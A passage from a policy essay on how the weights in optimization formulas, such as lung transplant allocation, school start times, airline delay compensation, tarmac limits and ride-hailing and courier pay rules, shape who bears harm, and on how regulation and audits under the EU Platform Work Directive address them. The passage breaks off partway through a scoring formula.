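| Distance 10%, urgency equal to later survival (adopted) | 260 | 353 |
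| Distance 20%, urgency equal to later survival | 280 | 236 |
| Distance 10%, urgency twice later survival | 231 | 345 |

In the simulations, doubling the weight on distance shortened the typical trip by a third but led to 20 more deaths. Giving urgency twice the weight of later survival prevented another 29 deaths on the waiting list, but slightly more recipients died within two years of their transplant. The committee could use the simulations to compare these trade-offs, but not to decide which one to accept.

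### A weight of 5 that was worth less than half a point

Patients with blood type O can normally receive lungs only from type O donors, while patients with other types can also use type O lungs. The score was supposed to make up for this. But according to Swanner's *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (2023), the rating scale was so steep that a type O patient was rated at only 9.1% and got 0.455 of the 5 points, while a type A patient got 0.0455. The difference was worth less than two percentage points on the urgency rating.

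The committee had considered giving type O patients more points but decided against it because its simulations predicted that these patients would get more transplants anyway. In the first three months under the new score, their transplants fell from 308 to 276, while transplants rose for every other blood type. Type O patients made up about half the waiting list, but their share of transplants dropped from 45.8% to 35.4%. The simulations had allowed patients to receive lungs from donors of any blood type, so some of the predicted transplants were medically impossible.

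The network left the weight at 5 and changed the rating scale. If *s* is the share of donors a patient can't use, divided by the share for type O, the new rating is

(25^*s* − 1)/24.

This gives type O patients all 5 points, type B 2.24, type A 0.30 and type AB none. The difference between types O and A is now worth almost 19 percentage points of urgency. The board approved the change on September 22, 2023, and it took effect five days later, according to *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants* from the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), the federal agency that oversees the network. HRSA's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase* reports that over the next three months, type O patients received 11.6% more lung-only transplants, and waiting-list death rates stayed about the same or fell for every blood type.

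A published weight can therefore mislead unless the scale it multiplies is published too. The network found its mistake within months because it had planned to count transplants by blood type. A firm that published its weights but not its results could make the same mistake for years.

Public control hasn't settled the argument over the weights. In November 2025 the network's board used an emergency procedure to raise the weight on distance from 10 to 15 and cut all the others in proportion. HRSA's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* cites a rise in organs going to patients out of order, and predicts that the change will reduce travel and simplify placement. The Lung Transplant Foundation, a patient group, objects that the board bypassed the usual advance public comment and overruled its own lung committee, which unanimously opposed the change. A study reported by RT Magazine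 found that policies emphasizing distance push hard-to-match patients, such as those with type O blood, further down the list. Cutting the other weights also reversed a little of the 2023 correction, leaving type O patients with 4.72 points instead of 5.

### Boston's school start times

In 2017 Boston's public school district asked a team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to redesign its bus routes and start times. The team included Dimitris Bertsimas, who co-wrote *The Price of Fairness*. According to *Smart Algorithmic Change Requires a Collaborative Political Process* (The Regulatory Review, 2019), the model was designed to start high schools later so that teenagers could get more sleep, and to get younger children home before dark. The model also accounted for the needs of disabled students, the cost of buses, and racial differences in who got the best start times.

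The plan did well by these measures. Before it, 39% of white students started between 8 and 9 a.m., the most desirable slot, and the share was lower in other groups. Under the plan, about 54% of students in every major racial and ethnic group would have started in that slot. It could also have saved up to $15 million a year.

But the plan changed 84% of start times, some by two hours or more, and the district announced it only nine months before it was due to begin. Some elementary schools would have moved from 9:30 to 7:15. WBUR's *After BPS Reschedules School Start Times By Computer, Parents Push Back* (2017) describes the family of a three-year-old whose school would have moved from 8:30 to 7:15. Parents said they would have to pay for more after-school care, rearrange their jobs and manage several bus schedules. Teenagers would have finished too late for work or sports. More than 8,000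 people signed a petition, and the district dropped the new times before the end of December. According to GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision to Change Start Times* (2017), the superintendent wrote to families that the disruption had been greater than intended.

What the objectors wanted counted was the cost of change itself. An optimizer could include it as a penalty such as

*s* × Σ *n*ⱼ |*t*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ⁰|,

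where *n* is the number of students at school *j*, *t* its new start time, *t*⁰ its old one and *s* the weight on stability. With *s* at zero, a 7:15 start scores the same whether the school used to open at 7:30 or 9:30. A higher *s* would have spared many families, but it would also have protected whoever already had a good start time. The Regulatory Review accepts that in Boston more stability would have meant less equity.

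The MIT team noticed that most critics came from wealthier areas, but the protests were not only a defense of privilege. The NAACP and a civil rights lawyers' group also opposed the plan, because poorer households have less flexibility to adjust. A start time that is equally good on paper can be harder for a parent who can't change shifts.

The district had held 17 community meetings and reached about 10,000 people, far more than the 196 who answered the lung survey, but the meetings hadn't made clear how the new times would affect families' days. The transplant network put a tool online that let anyone change the rules and see how sample patients would rank. A similar tool might have brought out the objections in Boston while the team could still adjust the model. The district did keep the new bus routes, which cut nearly 50 buses' worth of routes and saved $3 million to $5 million a year.

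### Could a law impose such weights on firms?

A law could require an airline or a delivery company to use weights chosen by the people affected, but those people would often disagree. On the evening of the held flight, the 12 connecting passengers would want a high weight on missed connections, and the 150 already seated might want a low one. Asking passengers before they book would help, because they don't yet know which group they will be in. Asking early wouldn't help with a shortcut through a town, where the residents and the drivers are mostly different people.

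People may also overstate their needs. Suppose each of the 12 passengers would lose only €20 by missing the flight, and nobody on board minds waiting. Leaving then costs €960 and holding costs €1,000, so the plane should leave. If each passenger claims a loss of €30, leaving appears to cost €1,080 and the plane waits. Lee and colleagues think such tactics would be nearly useless in their system, because each person's model takes part in many decisions that nobody can predict. But passengers can know that a larger claim can only help without predicting any of those decisions. The lung score limits this problem by making its weights add up to 100, so giving more to one factor means taking from another. When people's needs are weighed against a firm's money, respondents have no reason to hold back unless they expect to pay through higher fares.

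People's honest answers can depend on how they are asked. One member of the charity's staff thought about daily operations and favored short drives when she compared pairs of recipients, but favored poor neighborhoods when she wrote her own rule. She eventually chose the model based on her comparisons as more realistic. A regulator who had only asked her to write a rule would have recorded nearly the opposite priorities.

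Even if the weight were right, a firm would still control how the quantity it multiplies is measured. Suppose a law required a ride-hailing platform to count an hour of drivers' waiting as £10 of its own costs. If the platform counted waiting time only after the first 20 minutes, a driver who waited 25 minutes would be recorded as having waited five. A firm could deliberately make a weight nearly worthless in this way, as the transplant network accidentally did with type O patients' 5 points.

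Existing rules tend to leave the choice of weights to the operator. Queensland's staffing ratios and California's quota law limit what an employer may do but don't set the weights in its formula. Even for lungs, federal law requires the network to consider urgency, avoid futile transplants, promote access and place organs efficiently, but lets the network decide how much each counts. A payment required by law can act as a weight without any of these arrangements.

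### Bargaining over the formula

Workers can also negotiate the weights with their employer. According to *Algorithmic management isn't the problem* (2025), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, software sets the schedules of one in four workers in the European Union and assigns tasks to one in five. CEPS argues that before an employer buys or builds such a system, workers' representatives should help decide how it balances workers' interests against cost and productivity. Workers could set a range of weekly hours, a minimum rest period or the colleagues they prefer to work with, and the optimizer could treat each of these as a constraint or a term in its objective.

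Germany has gone some way toward this. A 2021 law gave works councils, the elected bodies that represent a firm's employees, stronger rights over the use of AI at work. It also lets them bring in outside technical experts. Expert help may matter as much as the stronger rights, since a council that doesn't understand a rating scale could win a higher weight that changes nothing.

Bargaining deals with several of the problems with mandated weights. A union that overstates how much its members dislike night shifts may have to give up part of a pay rise to avoid them, so it has a reason to find out what they really want. It can also reopen the agreement when the software produces bad rosters. And because it already speaks for many people, it avoids much of the difficulty that keeps thousands of scattered residents from organizing.

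However, the agreement protects only the people it covers. Suppose a hospital used the nurse rostering competition's formula, and a union persuaded it to double the penalty for refusing a request. The optimizer would now leave a post empty where it would once have refused two day-off requests to fill it. The nurses would get their days off and the hospital would save a shift's wages, but patients, who had no part in the negotiation, would have one fewer nurse. A legal minimum staffing level would limit the damage, and a patients' representative might object to the new weight.

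Bargaining also depends on having something to withhold. Nurses can refuse overtime or go on strike. Ride-hailing drivers can log off together, though the platform may find others to replace them. Residents of a street that a navigation app uses as a shortcut do no work for the app's operator and often buy nothing from it, so the operator has little reason to negotiate with them.

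## What happens when the law puts a price or a limit on harm?

People who can't bargain with a firm may still be able to get a law passed. A legislature can change the firm's decisions without seeing its formula, by making a harm expensive or forbidding it. A required payment for each unit of harm acts as a weight in the formula. A ban or a fixed limit, such as California's ban on unsafe quotas or Queensland's nurse ratios, acts as a hard constraint.

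Whether the law sets a price or a limit, the optimizer will search for the cheapest way to comply, which may not be the one lawmakers intended. Suppose a town charges a parcel company €1 for every van that uses a residential street between 7 and 9 a.m. Sending a van by the main road would cost the company €1.50, and sending it down the street at 6:45 would cost €0.20, so the optimizer picks 6:45. The town then counts no vans during the charging period, but the vans wake residents earlier than before.

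### A price on arriving late

Under European Union law, passengers who reach their final destination three or more hours late can claim compensation from the airline. The European Commission's *Commission welcomes landmark agreement on revised air passenger rights* (2026) gives the amounts as €250 for flights under 1,500 kilometers, €400 for flights up to 3,500 kilometers and longer flights within the EU, and €600 for all other flights. Passengers can also claim for missed connections and late cancellations. The amount doesn't depend on the ticket price. The airline owes no compensation if it proves that extraordinary circumstances, such as a storm, caused the delay and that no reasonable measure would have avoided it. It must still provide meals and a hotel.

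In the held-flight example, the 12 connecting passengers would arrive the next day, so each could claim at least €250 if the airline was to blame for the late inbound plane. Leaving on time would then cost the airline €3,720 instead of €720, so it would hold the flight. But €250 is more than the €150 each passenger loses, so the airline would hold the flight even if that cost €3,500, although leaving would cost the airline and passengers only €2,520 in total.

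In practice, the price is lower because many passengers never claim. The European consumer organization BEUC (2026) says that only 38% of eligible passengers exercise their rights. At that rate, a €250 entitlement costs the airline an average of €95. The plane in the example would still wait, even if only about one passenger in ten claimed. If a storm had delayed the inbound plane, however, the airline would owe no compensation and the flight would leave, although the passengers would lose just as much.

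Some passengers hire a claims agency, which pursues the airline in return for a share of the payment. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski (2018), in *Consumer Rights Improve Service Quality*, point out that these agencies exist because the payments are large enough to be worth suing over. A law that set compensation at €20 instead of €250 might therefore have much less than a twelfth of the effect, because hardly anyone would pursue the claims.

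### Covered and uncovered flights

Because the law covers only some flights, researchers can test whether it makes airlines more punctual. It applies to every flight leaving the EU, but to flights arriving from elsewhere only if an EU airline operates them. For example, French and American airlines both owe compensation for a long delay from Paris to New York, but only the French airline owes it from New York to Paris.

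Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski compared the scheduled and actual times of flights on the 15 busiest routes between the EU and the rest of the world, along with some routes that the law doesn't cover, from November 2016 to July 2017. They compared flights on the same route at the same time, and controlled for general differences between airlines and for the advantage an airline has at its own hub. On average, departure delays were 4.9 minutes shorter for covered flights, and arrival delays were 3.9 minutes shorter. This is a large effect, since the average departure delay on international routes was about ten minutes. The published version, *Can consumer rights improve on-time performance?* (2023), reports that covered flights were also 5% more likely to arrive on time.

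The law reduced delays by 7.8 minutes on the least competitive routes and 2.5 minutes on the most competitive. Where passengers can't easily switch to another airline, a delay loses the airline few future bookings, so the payment the law requires has more effect.

Airlines can also make delays look shorter without arriving any earlier. The US government publishes the share of each airline's flights that arrive within 15 minutes of schedule. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski cite research by Forbes and colleagues, who found that publishing this figure had no effect on average delays. Airlines had lengthened their scheduled flight times and hurried only the flights about to miss the 15-minute cutoff. The European result doesn't seem to come from longer schedules, because covered flights also departed more punctually and their airlines ran tighter schedules than competitors did.

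The payment starts at three hours but also shortens delays of a few minutes, which Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski attribute to connections. A passenger whose flight lands 25 minutes late can miss the next one and arrive five hours late, so an airline with many connecting passengers has a reason to prevent short delays too. They found the strongest effect among traditional airlines, most of which run connecting hubs. The law might do less for passengers on a low-cost airline that sells few connections. The study covers intercontinental routes, so we can't tell from it how much the law improves short flights within Europe.

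### What does punctuality cost?

At the official European values of passengers' time, 3.9 minutes is worth about €1.33 to someone on a personal trip and €3.25 to someone on business. Every passenger benefits, including those who never claim.

Estimates of what the airlines pay for it vary widely. Reynaert (2025), in *APRA Report Relies on Flawed Comparators and Ignores Long-Term Delay Trends*, puts the cost at €8 per passenger, based on a forecast for the European Commission. Reynaert is a senior vice president of IATA, the airlines' association. APRA, an association of claims companies, puts the cost at €1.73 per passenger, but Reynaert says this figure leaves out hotels, meals and claims handling.

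Most compensation only moves money from airlines to passengers, so subtracting either figure from the value of the time saved would be a mistake. The real costs are the spare planes and crews that airlines keep ready, and the time and legal fees that both sides spend on claims. Passengers as a group may also pay for their own compensation through higher fares.

Reynaert objects that the law can't be working because delays in Europe have grown since it took effect. But traffic has grown too, and air traffic control has become more congested. The comparison of covered and uncovered flights largely avoids this problem, because airlines on the same route at the same time face much the same congestion. The objection is stronger against a later report that the two economists wrote for APRA, which compares Europe with the United States, where the weather and air traffic control differ. SkyRefund's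 *New Analysis* (2025), a claims company's summary of that report, states that the law cut delays by 70%.

### The jump at three hours

An airline passenger who arrives two hours and 59 minutes late gets no compensation, while one who arrives a minute later gets €250. The amount mostly stays the same for longer delays. Reynaert argues that this makes airlines' operations centers favor flights approaching the three-hour cutoff over flights already past it.

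Suppose an airline has one spare crew and two late flights, each with 150 passengers entitled to €250:

| | Delay without the crew | Delay with the crew | Passengers' time saved | Compensation avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 3 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min | 75 hours | €37,500 |
| Flight B | 9 h | 5 h | 600 hours | €0 |

An optimizer that counted only compensation would send the crew to flight A, although sending it to flight B would save passengers eight times as much time. A real airline also pays for meals, sometimes hotel rooms, and disruption to later flights, so it might still help flight B. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski found no sign that airlines reacted to the threshold, but they measured delays on whole flights, not how airlines chose between two delayed flights.

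Airlines wanted to owe compensation for delays only after five hours, instead of three. *From three to five hours*, by A4E, a lobby group for European airlines, gives the example of a damaged plane in Brussels that is due to fly to Tenerife. Repairing it would take at least nine hours, while a replacement could be ready in just under five. Under the three-hour cutoff, the airline owes the same compensation either way. With a five-hour cutoff, it could avoid paying by sending the replacement. A4E says that airlines could shorten up to 40% of delays longer than three hours with the extra time, but doesn't show how it calculated the figure.

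The example identifies a real weakness, but a later cutoff would create the same problem at a later hour. An airline that now hurries to cut a four-hour delay to less than three hours would no longer save any compensation by doing so. If the airline instead owed each passenger €50 for every hour of delay, the replacement plane would save it about €30,000 on 150 passengers, and shortening any other delay by an hour would save €7,500. CBS News' *White House drops plan to make airlines pay travelers for delayed flights* describes a US proposal closer to this, with payments of $200 to $300 for domestic delays of at least three hours and up to $775 for delays of at least nine. The government withdrew the plan in November 2025.

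Reynaert (2026) also argues in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of European Air Passenger Rights* that the three-hour limit encourages airlines to cancel flights when passengers would prefer to arrive late. But passengers can claim the same amount for a late cancellation as for a long delay, so compensation alone doesn't make canceling cheaper. It gives the airline no extra reason to operate a flight that will be four hours late. A five-hour cutoff would provide that reason, because the airline would owe compensation for canceling the flight but not for the delay.

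### Flying less, or charging someone else

Airlines can also reduce the compensation they owe by offering fewer flights. ERA, the association of Europe's regional airlines, reports that Tus Airways paid €950,000 in compensation in 2018 on a turnover of €18 million. The next year the airline dropped every route with uncertain profits or a high risk of delay. It also planned two round trips a day for each plane instead of three or four. The lighter schedule leaves more time to recover from a late flight, but some people lose a route, and they aren't counted as delayed. ERA lobbies for the airlines, and a small carrier like Tus may have had other reasons to cut routes, but an optimizer that included compensation in its costs could well make the same choice.

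Reynaert's best point is that the compensation law gives air traffic controllers no reason to reduce the delays they cause, which have doubled in Europe over the last decade. A price changes the behavior of whoever pays it, and an airline that pays for a delay somebody else caused may add slack to its schedule but can't hire more controllers. The law partly accounts for this by treating events such as controllers' strikes as extraordinary circumstances.

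### The reform of 2026

In 2013, the European Commission proposed lengthening the delay after which air passengers can claim compensation. Parliament opposed weakening passengers' rights, and national governments disagreed among themselves for more than a decade (Kiss, *Air passenger rights*, 2026). By 2025, the governments wanted a threshold of four hours for most flights and six for long ones. The agreement of June 2026 kept the existing three-hour threshold and compensation amounts. Parliament approved it on July 7 by 646 votes to 12 (European Parliament, *Air passenger rights*, 2026).

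The reform, Regulation (EU) 2026/2202, formally took effect on October 22, 2026. But SkyRefund's *What the EU's 2026 Passenger Rights Reform Means for You* (2026) notes that most of the new rules apply only from October 23, 2027, so airlines' recovery software is still subject to the old ones.

The reform keeps compensation amounts the same but may raise the average cost of a delay to the airline. Airlines will have four days after a disruption to send passengers instructions for claiming. If this increased the share who claim from 38% to 60%, a €250 entitlement would cost the airline an average of €150 per entitled passenger instead of €95, which would equal each passenger's loss in the held-flight example.

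Airlines will also be able to halve the payment on their longest journeys, from €600 to €300, if passengers arrive between three and four hours late. This gives an airline a reason to limit the delay even after it has missed the three-hour cutoff.

### Three hours on the tarmac

In February 2007 a blizzard trapped passengers on planes at New York's Kennedy airport for as long as seven hours, often without food. The planes had left their gates and couldn't get back. The US government responded with a rule, in force since April 2010, that gives airlines three hours to take off or let passengers get off. International flights have four hours.

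An airline that breaks the tarmac delay rule risks a fine of up to $27,500 per passenger, or about $4.1 million for a plane carrying 150. At the maximum fine, the rule is effectively a hard constraint, because almost no delay would be worth that much to an airline. Actual fines have been far lower. Yan, Vaze and colleagues report in *Tarmac Delay Policies* that the government had imposed a total of $5.24 million in fines by January 2015. The largest was $1.6 million for 16 Southwest flights, or $100,000 per flight.

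Airlines nevertheless treated the limit almost as a ban. Before the rule, an average of 1,408 flights a year waited three hours or more to take off. In 2011–2013 the average was fewer than six. Scheduled flights fell by only 14%, so lighter traffic can't explain the change.

But an airline can also keep a plane from waiting three hours by canceling its flight. Passengers have to be off the plane by the deadline, so the pilot must leave the line for takeoff well before then. A plane that has waited two hours and 20 minutes might take off in 30 minutes or still be waiting an hour later, and canceling the flight avoids the risk of a fine. A government study that Yan and colleagues cite found that flights that had waited between two and three hours were 359% more likely to be canceled in 2010 than in 2009, and those that had waited between one and two hours were 214% more likely.

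### Three minutes of delay for one minute on the plane

Yan and colleagues estimated whether passengers gained overall. Using all domestic flights from 2007, they simulated what would have happened if airlines had canceled every flight that waited more than three hours to take off. The simulation rebooked the passengers on the next flights with free seats and moved up the other planes in line.

Passengers on the canceled flights would have arrived an average of 617 minutes late, instead of 283. Barnhart, Fearing and colleagues (2015), in *Analysis of Passenger Delays and the Tarmac Delay Rule*, give the totals for this rule and for several alternatives, in millions of passenger-minutes:

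| Rule | Less time on the tarmac | More delay in arriving | Extra delay per tarmac minute saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-hour limit | 77.1 | 291.3 | 3.8 |
| 3-hour limit (the actual rule) | 19.3 | 57.3 | 3.0 |
| 4-hour limit | 2.3 | 6.0 | 2.6 |
| 3-hour limit, flights due to leave before 5 p.m. | 10.3 | 10.0 | 1.0 |
| 3.5-hour limit, flights due to leave before 5 p.m. | 4.6 | 2.2 | 0.5 |

The actual rule therefore adds about three minutes of delay for every minute of waiting on a parked plane that it prevents. The time of day matters more than the length of the limit. Passengers can often leave the same afternoon if their flight is canceled in the morning, but they may have to stay the night if it is canceled in the evening.

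Yan and colleagues recommend the last version, which has the best ratio, but it prevents less than a quarter as much waiting on the tarmac as the actual rule. Whether that is better depends on how much worse it is to sit on a parked plane than to arrive late. Someone who would accept a two-minute delay to avoid a minute on the tarmac should prefer the three-hour limit for flights before 5 p.m. It saves 5.7 million more minutes on the tarmac than the researchers' version and adds 7.8 million more minutes of delay, or 1.4 for each minute saved. Extending that limit to evening flights is harder to defend, because each further minute saved adds more than five minutes of delay.

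The simulation may exaggerate the harm, because it assumes that airlines cancel every flight that would have broken the limit. Gnutzmann and Śpiewanowski suggest that an airline can let passengers off and board them again later at fairly low cost. But the simulation also leaves out the extra cancellations of flights that had waited less than three hours, many of which would have taken off in time. It counts only minutes of delay, too. Being stuck for seven hours on a plane without food or a working toilet could do harm that an average doesn't capture, and a limit may be the right way to prevent that even if it adds to the total delay.

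A small change to the limit could help. Yan and colleagues propose stopping the clock when the plane starts back to the gate, instead of when passengers get off. A pilot could then stay in line longer without risking a fine. The new European law, *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), also gives passengers on a delayed plane a right to get off, with exceptions. For example, an airline that is about to let passengers off may refuse if air traffic control tells it that the plane can take off imminently.

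The effect of the American limit depends on whether airlines still expect fines. TravelPulse's *U.S Department of Transportation Watchdog Wants to Soften Fines, Enforcement Against Airlines* describes a policy under which officials first try to help an airline comply and reserve penalties mainly for widespread, serious or intentional violations. If an airline expected a small fine or none, its optimizer could treat the three-hour limit as a soft constraint. That might reduce cancellations but bring back some very long waits.

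### New York's price on waiting drivers

Ride-hailing platforms can add drivers without paying for the time they spend waiting. New York City tried to change this in 2019 with a minimum payment for each trip:

minimum pay = (*a* × miles + *b* × minutes) / *U*.

Here *a* covers the cost of running the car, *b* pays for the driver's time, and *U* is the utilization rate, the share of logged-in time that drivers spend with a passenger. The city started with 63.1 cents a mile, 28.7 cents a minute and a utilization rate of 58%, so a 30-minute trip of 7.5 miles paid the driver at least $23.

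Dividing by the utilization rate, *U*, makes the platform pay for drivers' waiting time through the price of each trip. Suppose a half-hour trip comes to $12 before the division. The platform must then pay the driver at least $24 at a utilization rate of 50%, or $20 at 60%, which is a sixth less. The driver earns $24 an hour in both cases, by completing one such trip an hour at 50% and 1.2 trips at 60%.

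Under the formula, the platform saves money when its drivers wait less, so it has a reason to dispatch them better and to stop recruiting more drivers than it needs. British drivers' pay doesn't create this incentive. But the platform can also raise the rate by changing who counts as logged in.

In 2024 Uber and Lyft began locking New York drivers out of their apps when demand was low. Suppose 100 drivers want to work during an hour with enough demand for 100 half-hour trips. If all of them log in, the utilization rate, which is the share of their logged-in time spent on trips, is 50%. If the platform admits only 83, they complete the same trips and the rate rises to about 60%. Once the city uses the new rate in its minimum-pay formula, the minimum pay for the 100 trips falls from $2,400 to $2,000.

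If the other 17 drivers have something better to do, little is lost. But if they sit in their cars waiting for the app to let them in, just as many people give up the hour as before, and they share $2,000 instead of $2,400 because the formula no longer counts the 17 drivers' waiting. In 2024, Bloomberg reported in *How Uber and Lyft Used a Loophole to Deny NYC Drivers Millions in Pay* that the lockouts threatened to cost drivers millions of dollars this way.

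The city applied one utilization rate to the whole industry. A platform that locks drivers out has slower pickups, but its competitors share the benefit of the higher rate. Its locked-out drivers may also log in to another platform and lower the rate there, which gives that platform a reason to lock drivers out too.

Uber and Lyft blamed the lockouts on the formula, arguing that a rule that raises pay when drivers are idle forces them to limit how many can log in. This is partly right, because a platform that must pay for waiting time has a reason to reduce it, and fewer drivers waiting in traffic was one of the benefits the city could expect. But a lockout with no warning leaves drivers with the loss, because someone who has rented a car for the week and driven into Manhattan can't easily use the lost hour for something else.

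In June 2025 the city's Taxi and Limousine Commission raised minimum pay by 5% and adopted restrictions on lockouts, including advance notice to drivers. Notice doesn't stop a platform from limiting the number of drivers, but it lets them plan around the limit. The time they still spend waiting is then more likely to count in the pay formula.

### Seattle's price on each delivery

Since January 2024, Seattle has required delivery apps to pay drivers at least 44 cents a minute and 74 cents a mile while they work on an order, with a minimum of $5. The law doesn't make the apps pay for time between orders.

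An, Garin and Kovak (2025), in *Delivering Higher Pay?*, studied the law's effect on drivers' earnings. The apps' average base pay per delivery rose from about $5 to more than $12. But tips fell, and drivers who were active before the law completed fewer deliveries. Their monthly earnings didn't change. They didn't cut their hours, but they spent more of them waiting for orders.

The researchers attribute this to *free entry*, meaning anyone who wants to deliver can sign up. Higher pay attracts new drivers, who take some of the orders, and they keep coming until an hour on the app is worth no more than before.

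In a made-up example, 100 drivers share 200 orders an hour and receive $10 per order, including the tip, so each earns $20 an hour. The law raises the total to $15 per order. The apps charge customers more, and orders fall to 180 an hour. If the number of drivers stayed the same, each would earn $27 an hour. But other people willing to deliver for $20 an hour sign up until there are 135 drivers, each completing one and a third orders an hour and earning $20.

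Customers now pay drivers a total of $2,700 an hour instead of $2,000, but none of the original drivers is better off. The extra $700 goes to 35 new drivers, who gain only the difference between $20 an hour and the value of whatever else they would do with that time. Drivers as a group now work 35 more hours to deliver 20 fewer orders.

A minimum payment could still help drivers if few new people were able to join, because the existing drivers would keep more of the increase. New York had capped the number of licensed ride-hailing vehicles in 2018, so large numbers of new drivers couldn't join when its pay rule took effect. Tips may have fallen because customers were also paying new fees that the apps had added in response to the law, rather than because customers had become less generous.

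### New York's price on couriers' time

New York chose a different rule for couriers who deliver restaurant meals. Since December 2023 the apps have had to pay them a minimum hourly rate, not counting tips. It started at $17.96 and reached $21.44 in April 2025. An app can pay for all the time its couriers are connected, including time spent waiting. If its couriers are busy enough, it can instead pay only for delivery time at a higher rate, which was about 50 cents a minute at first. That rate is the hourly minimum divided by a utilization rate of 60%, much like the formula for ride-hailing drivers.

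A platform that pays for waiting has a reason to keep new drivers from joining when there isn't enough work. In the invented example, suppose the law guaranteed drivers $27 for every logged-in hour instead of $15 per order. To deliver 180 orders an hour at two per driver, the platform would need 90 drivers and would pay them $2,430. Admitting 135 would raise that to $3,645 for the same deliveries, so it would admit only 90, each earning $7 an hour more than before the law. Ten of the original 100 drivers would lose their work, and the 35 who would have joined under Seattle's rule couldn't sign up.

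The apps responded by limiting when couriers could log in, so people who wanted more hours bore part of the cost of higher pay. Uber Eats and DoorDash also moved the tip request to after the customer placed the order. Tips didn't count toward the minimum pay, so the apps lost nothing directly when customers tipped less, and a smaller total at checkout made the order look cheaper.

Seattle's rule still lets anyone log in, but drivers bear the cost of waiting. Under New York's rule, couriers who get a shift earn more for it but lose some freedom to choose their hours, which Chen and colleagues found Uber drivers value highly. A courier who relies on the apps for a full week's income would probably gain from New York's rule if they can get shifts regularly, while someone who delivers only during a free hour on a quiet afternoon may not get a shift at all.

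## What can regulators and outside auditors find out?

A courier who can't get a shift may want to know why the app gave it to somebody else. Suppose an app ranks its couriers by a score, and Marta, who is near the bottom, finds that every Saturday shift has gone. Someone looking into her complaint could examine four things:

- the *data*, such as whether the app recorded her as missing a shift that she had canceled in time
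- the *decision*, meaning whether the software applied its own rules to her correctly
- the *outcomes*, such as whether couriers with children get fewer shifts than others
- the *objective*, meaning whether the app should rank couriers this way at all, and how much each part of the score should count.

An optimizer can use accurate data and calculate correctly but still cause harm because of its objective. In the held-flight example, an auditor who checked the passenger list and redid the arithmetic would find no mistake. Only someone who looked at the formula would see that it left out the passengers' losses. Comparing outcomes can give an auditor reason to suspect that a formula omits someone's losses, but can't prove it.

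### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (the Platform Work Directive) applies to companies that organize paid work through an app or website and use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. It covers ordinary dispatch optimizers, because the systems don't have to use AI. Most of its rules on algorithmic management protect self-employed workers as well as employees.

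The directive requires platforms to tell workers and their representatives what kinds of decisions the software makes, what data it uses, and which main parameters it considers, with their relative importance. Representatives must get the details before the platform introduces a system or changes it in a way that affects working conditions. The list of parameters is the closest the directive comes to requiring disclosure of an objective function. But platforms don't have to state a parameter's importance as a number, and even a numerical weight can mislead if the scale it multiplies isn't given, as happened with the lung score for patients with blood type O. It is also unclear whether the platform's own profit on an order would count as a main parameter.

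At least every two years, a platform must evaluate how its automated decisions affect workers, and it must involve their representatives. The staff who carry out the evaluation must have the authority to override the software, and the platform may not punish them for using it. Only a human being may suspend or close an account. If the evaluation finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must prevent a repeat, if necessary by changing the system or ending its use. However, long unpaid waits may infringe nobody's rights. The platform could then describe them accurately in its evaluation and still keep the objective that causes them.

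Workers can ask for an explanation of any automated decision. If they ask the platform to review a serious one, such as a refusal to pay, it must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed their rights, the platform has to correct it or pay compensation.

The safety rules go further because they can apply even when the platform followed its own rules in every decision. Platforms must assess whether their systems create risks of accidents, stress or physical strain, and may not use them in a way that puts "undue pressure" on workers. If a system shortens delivery deadlines because riders keep hurrying, the platform could be breaking this rule even if all its data are accurate. The safety rules cover only people in an employment relationship, but the directive makes that status easier to establish by presuming employment where the facts show that the platform directs and controls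 the work.

On request, platforms must also give authorities and workers' representatives the average hours and income of regular workers. These averages can hide large differences, as Uber's steady 25% take rate did.

### Four countries out of 27

EU countries had until December 2, 2026, to write the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026), which draws on a survey by the news site EUobserver. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had met parts of the directive.

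Until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company, although existing data protection law still applies. About 43 million people in the EU work through apps, and they can lose their income overnight if an app deactivates their accounts (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*). Unions fear that some governments will use the new laws to weaken existing protections (Stawiska, 2026, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery*), although the directive forbids using it as a reason to do so.

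In Germany, some food-delivery couriers work for a subcontractor that supplies labor to the platform. The directive requires countries to give these couriers the same protection as those the platform hires directly. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) goes further and supports banning subcontracted labor in food delivery, so that the company whose software manages the couriers would also employ them.

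Platforms have mostly objected to the presumption of employment, arguing that workers would lose their flexible hours. Many drivers value that flexibility. But a platform can explain a decision or let someone contest it without making anyone an employee, so the objection is a poor argument against most of the rules on algorithmic management.

### What inspectors found at Foodinho

Italy's data protection authority has twice investigated Foodinho, a delivery platform. Foodinho runs the Italian business of Glovo, which the German company Delivery Hero bought in 2022, according to Eurofound (2024). The authority was enforcing the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, and Italian labor law.

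The first investigation ended in June 2021 with a €2.6 million fine. Garante Privacy's *Abstract of Italian SA’s order as issued against Foodinho S.r.l* describes two automated systems: an "excellence system" that ranked riders for booking shifts, and software called Jarvis that allocated orders. Foodinho hadn't properly explained these systems to riders or given them adequate ways to contest the results. The authority ordered the company to do both, to check the systems regularly for accuracy, and to prevent discriminatory use of customers' feedback.

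The second investigation began after newspapers reported that an automatic account-closure notice had gone to a rider who had died following a crash during a delivery. Inspectors visited Foodinho three times between December 2022 and July 2023, watched staff use the platform and examined its databases.

Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 13 novembre 2024* (2024) sets out what they found. The weights in the excellence score varied by city, and in Florence the formula was

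score = 0.45*C* + 0.05*N* + 0.33*R* + 0.17*H*.

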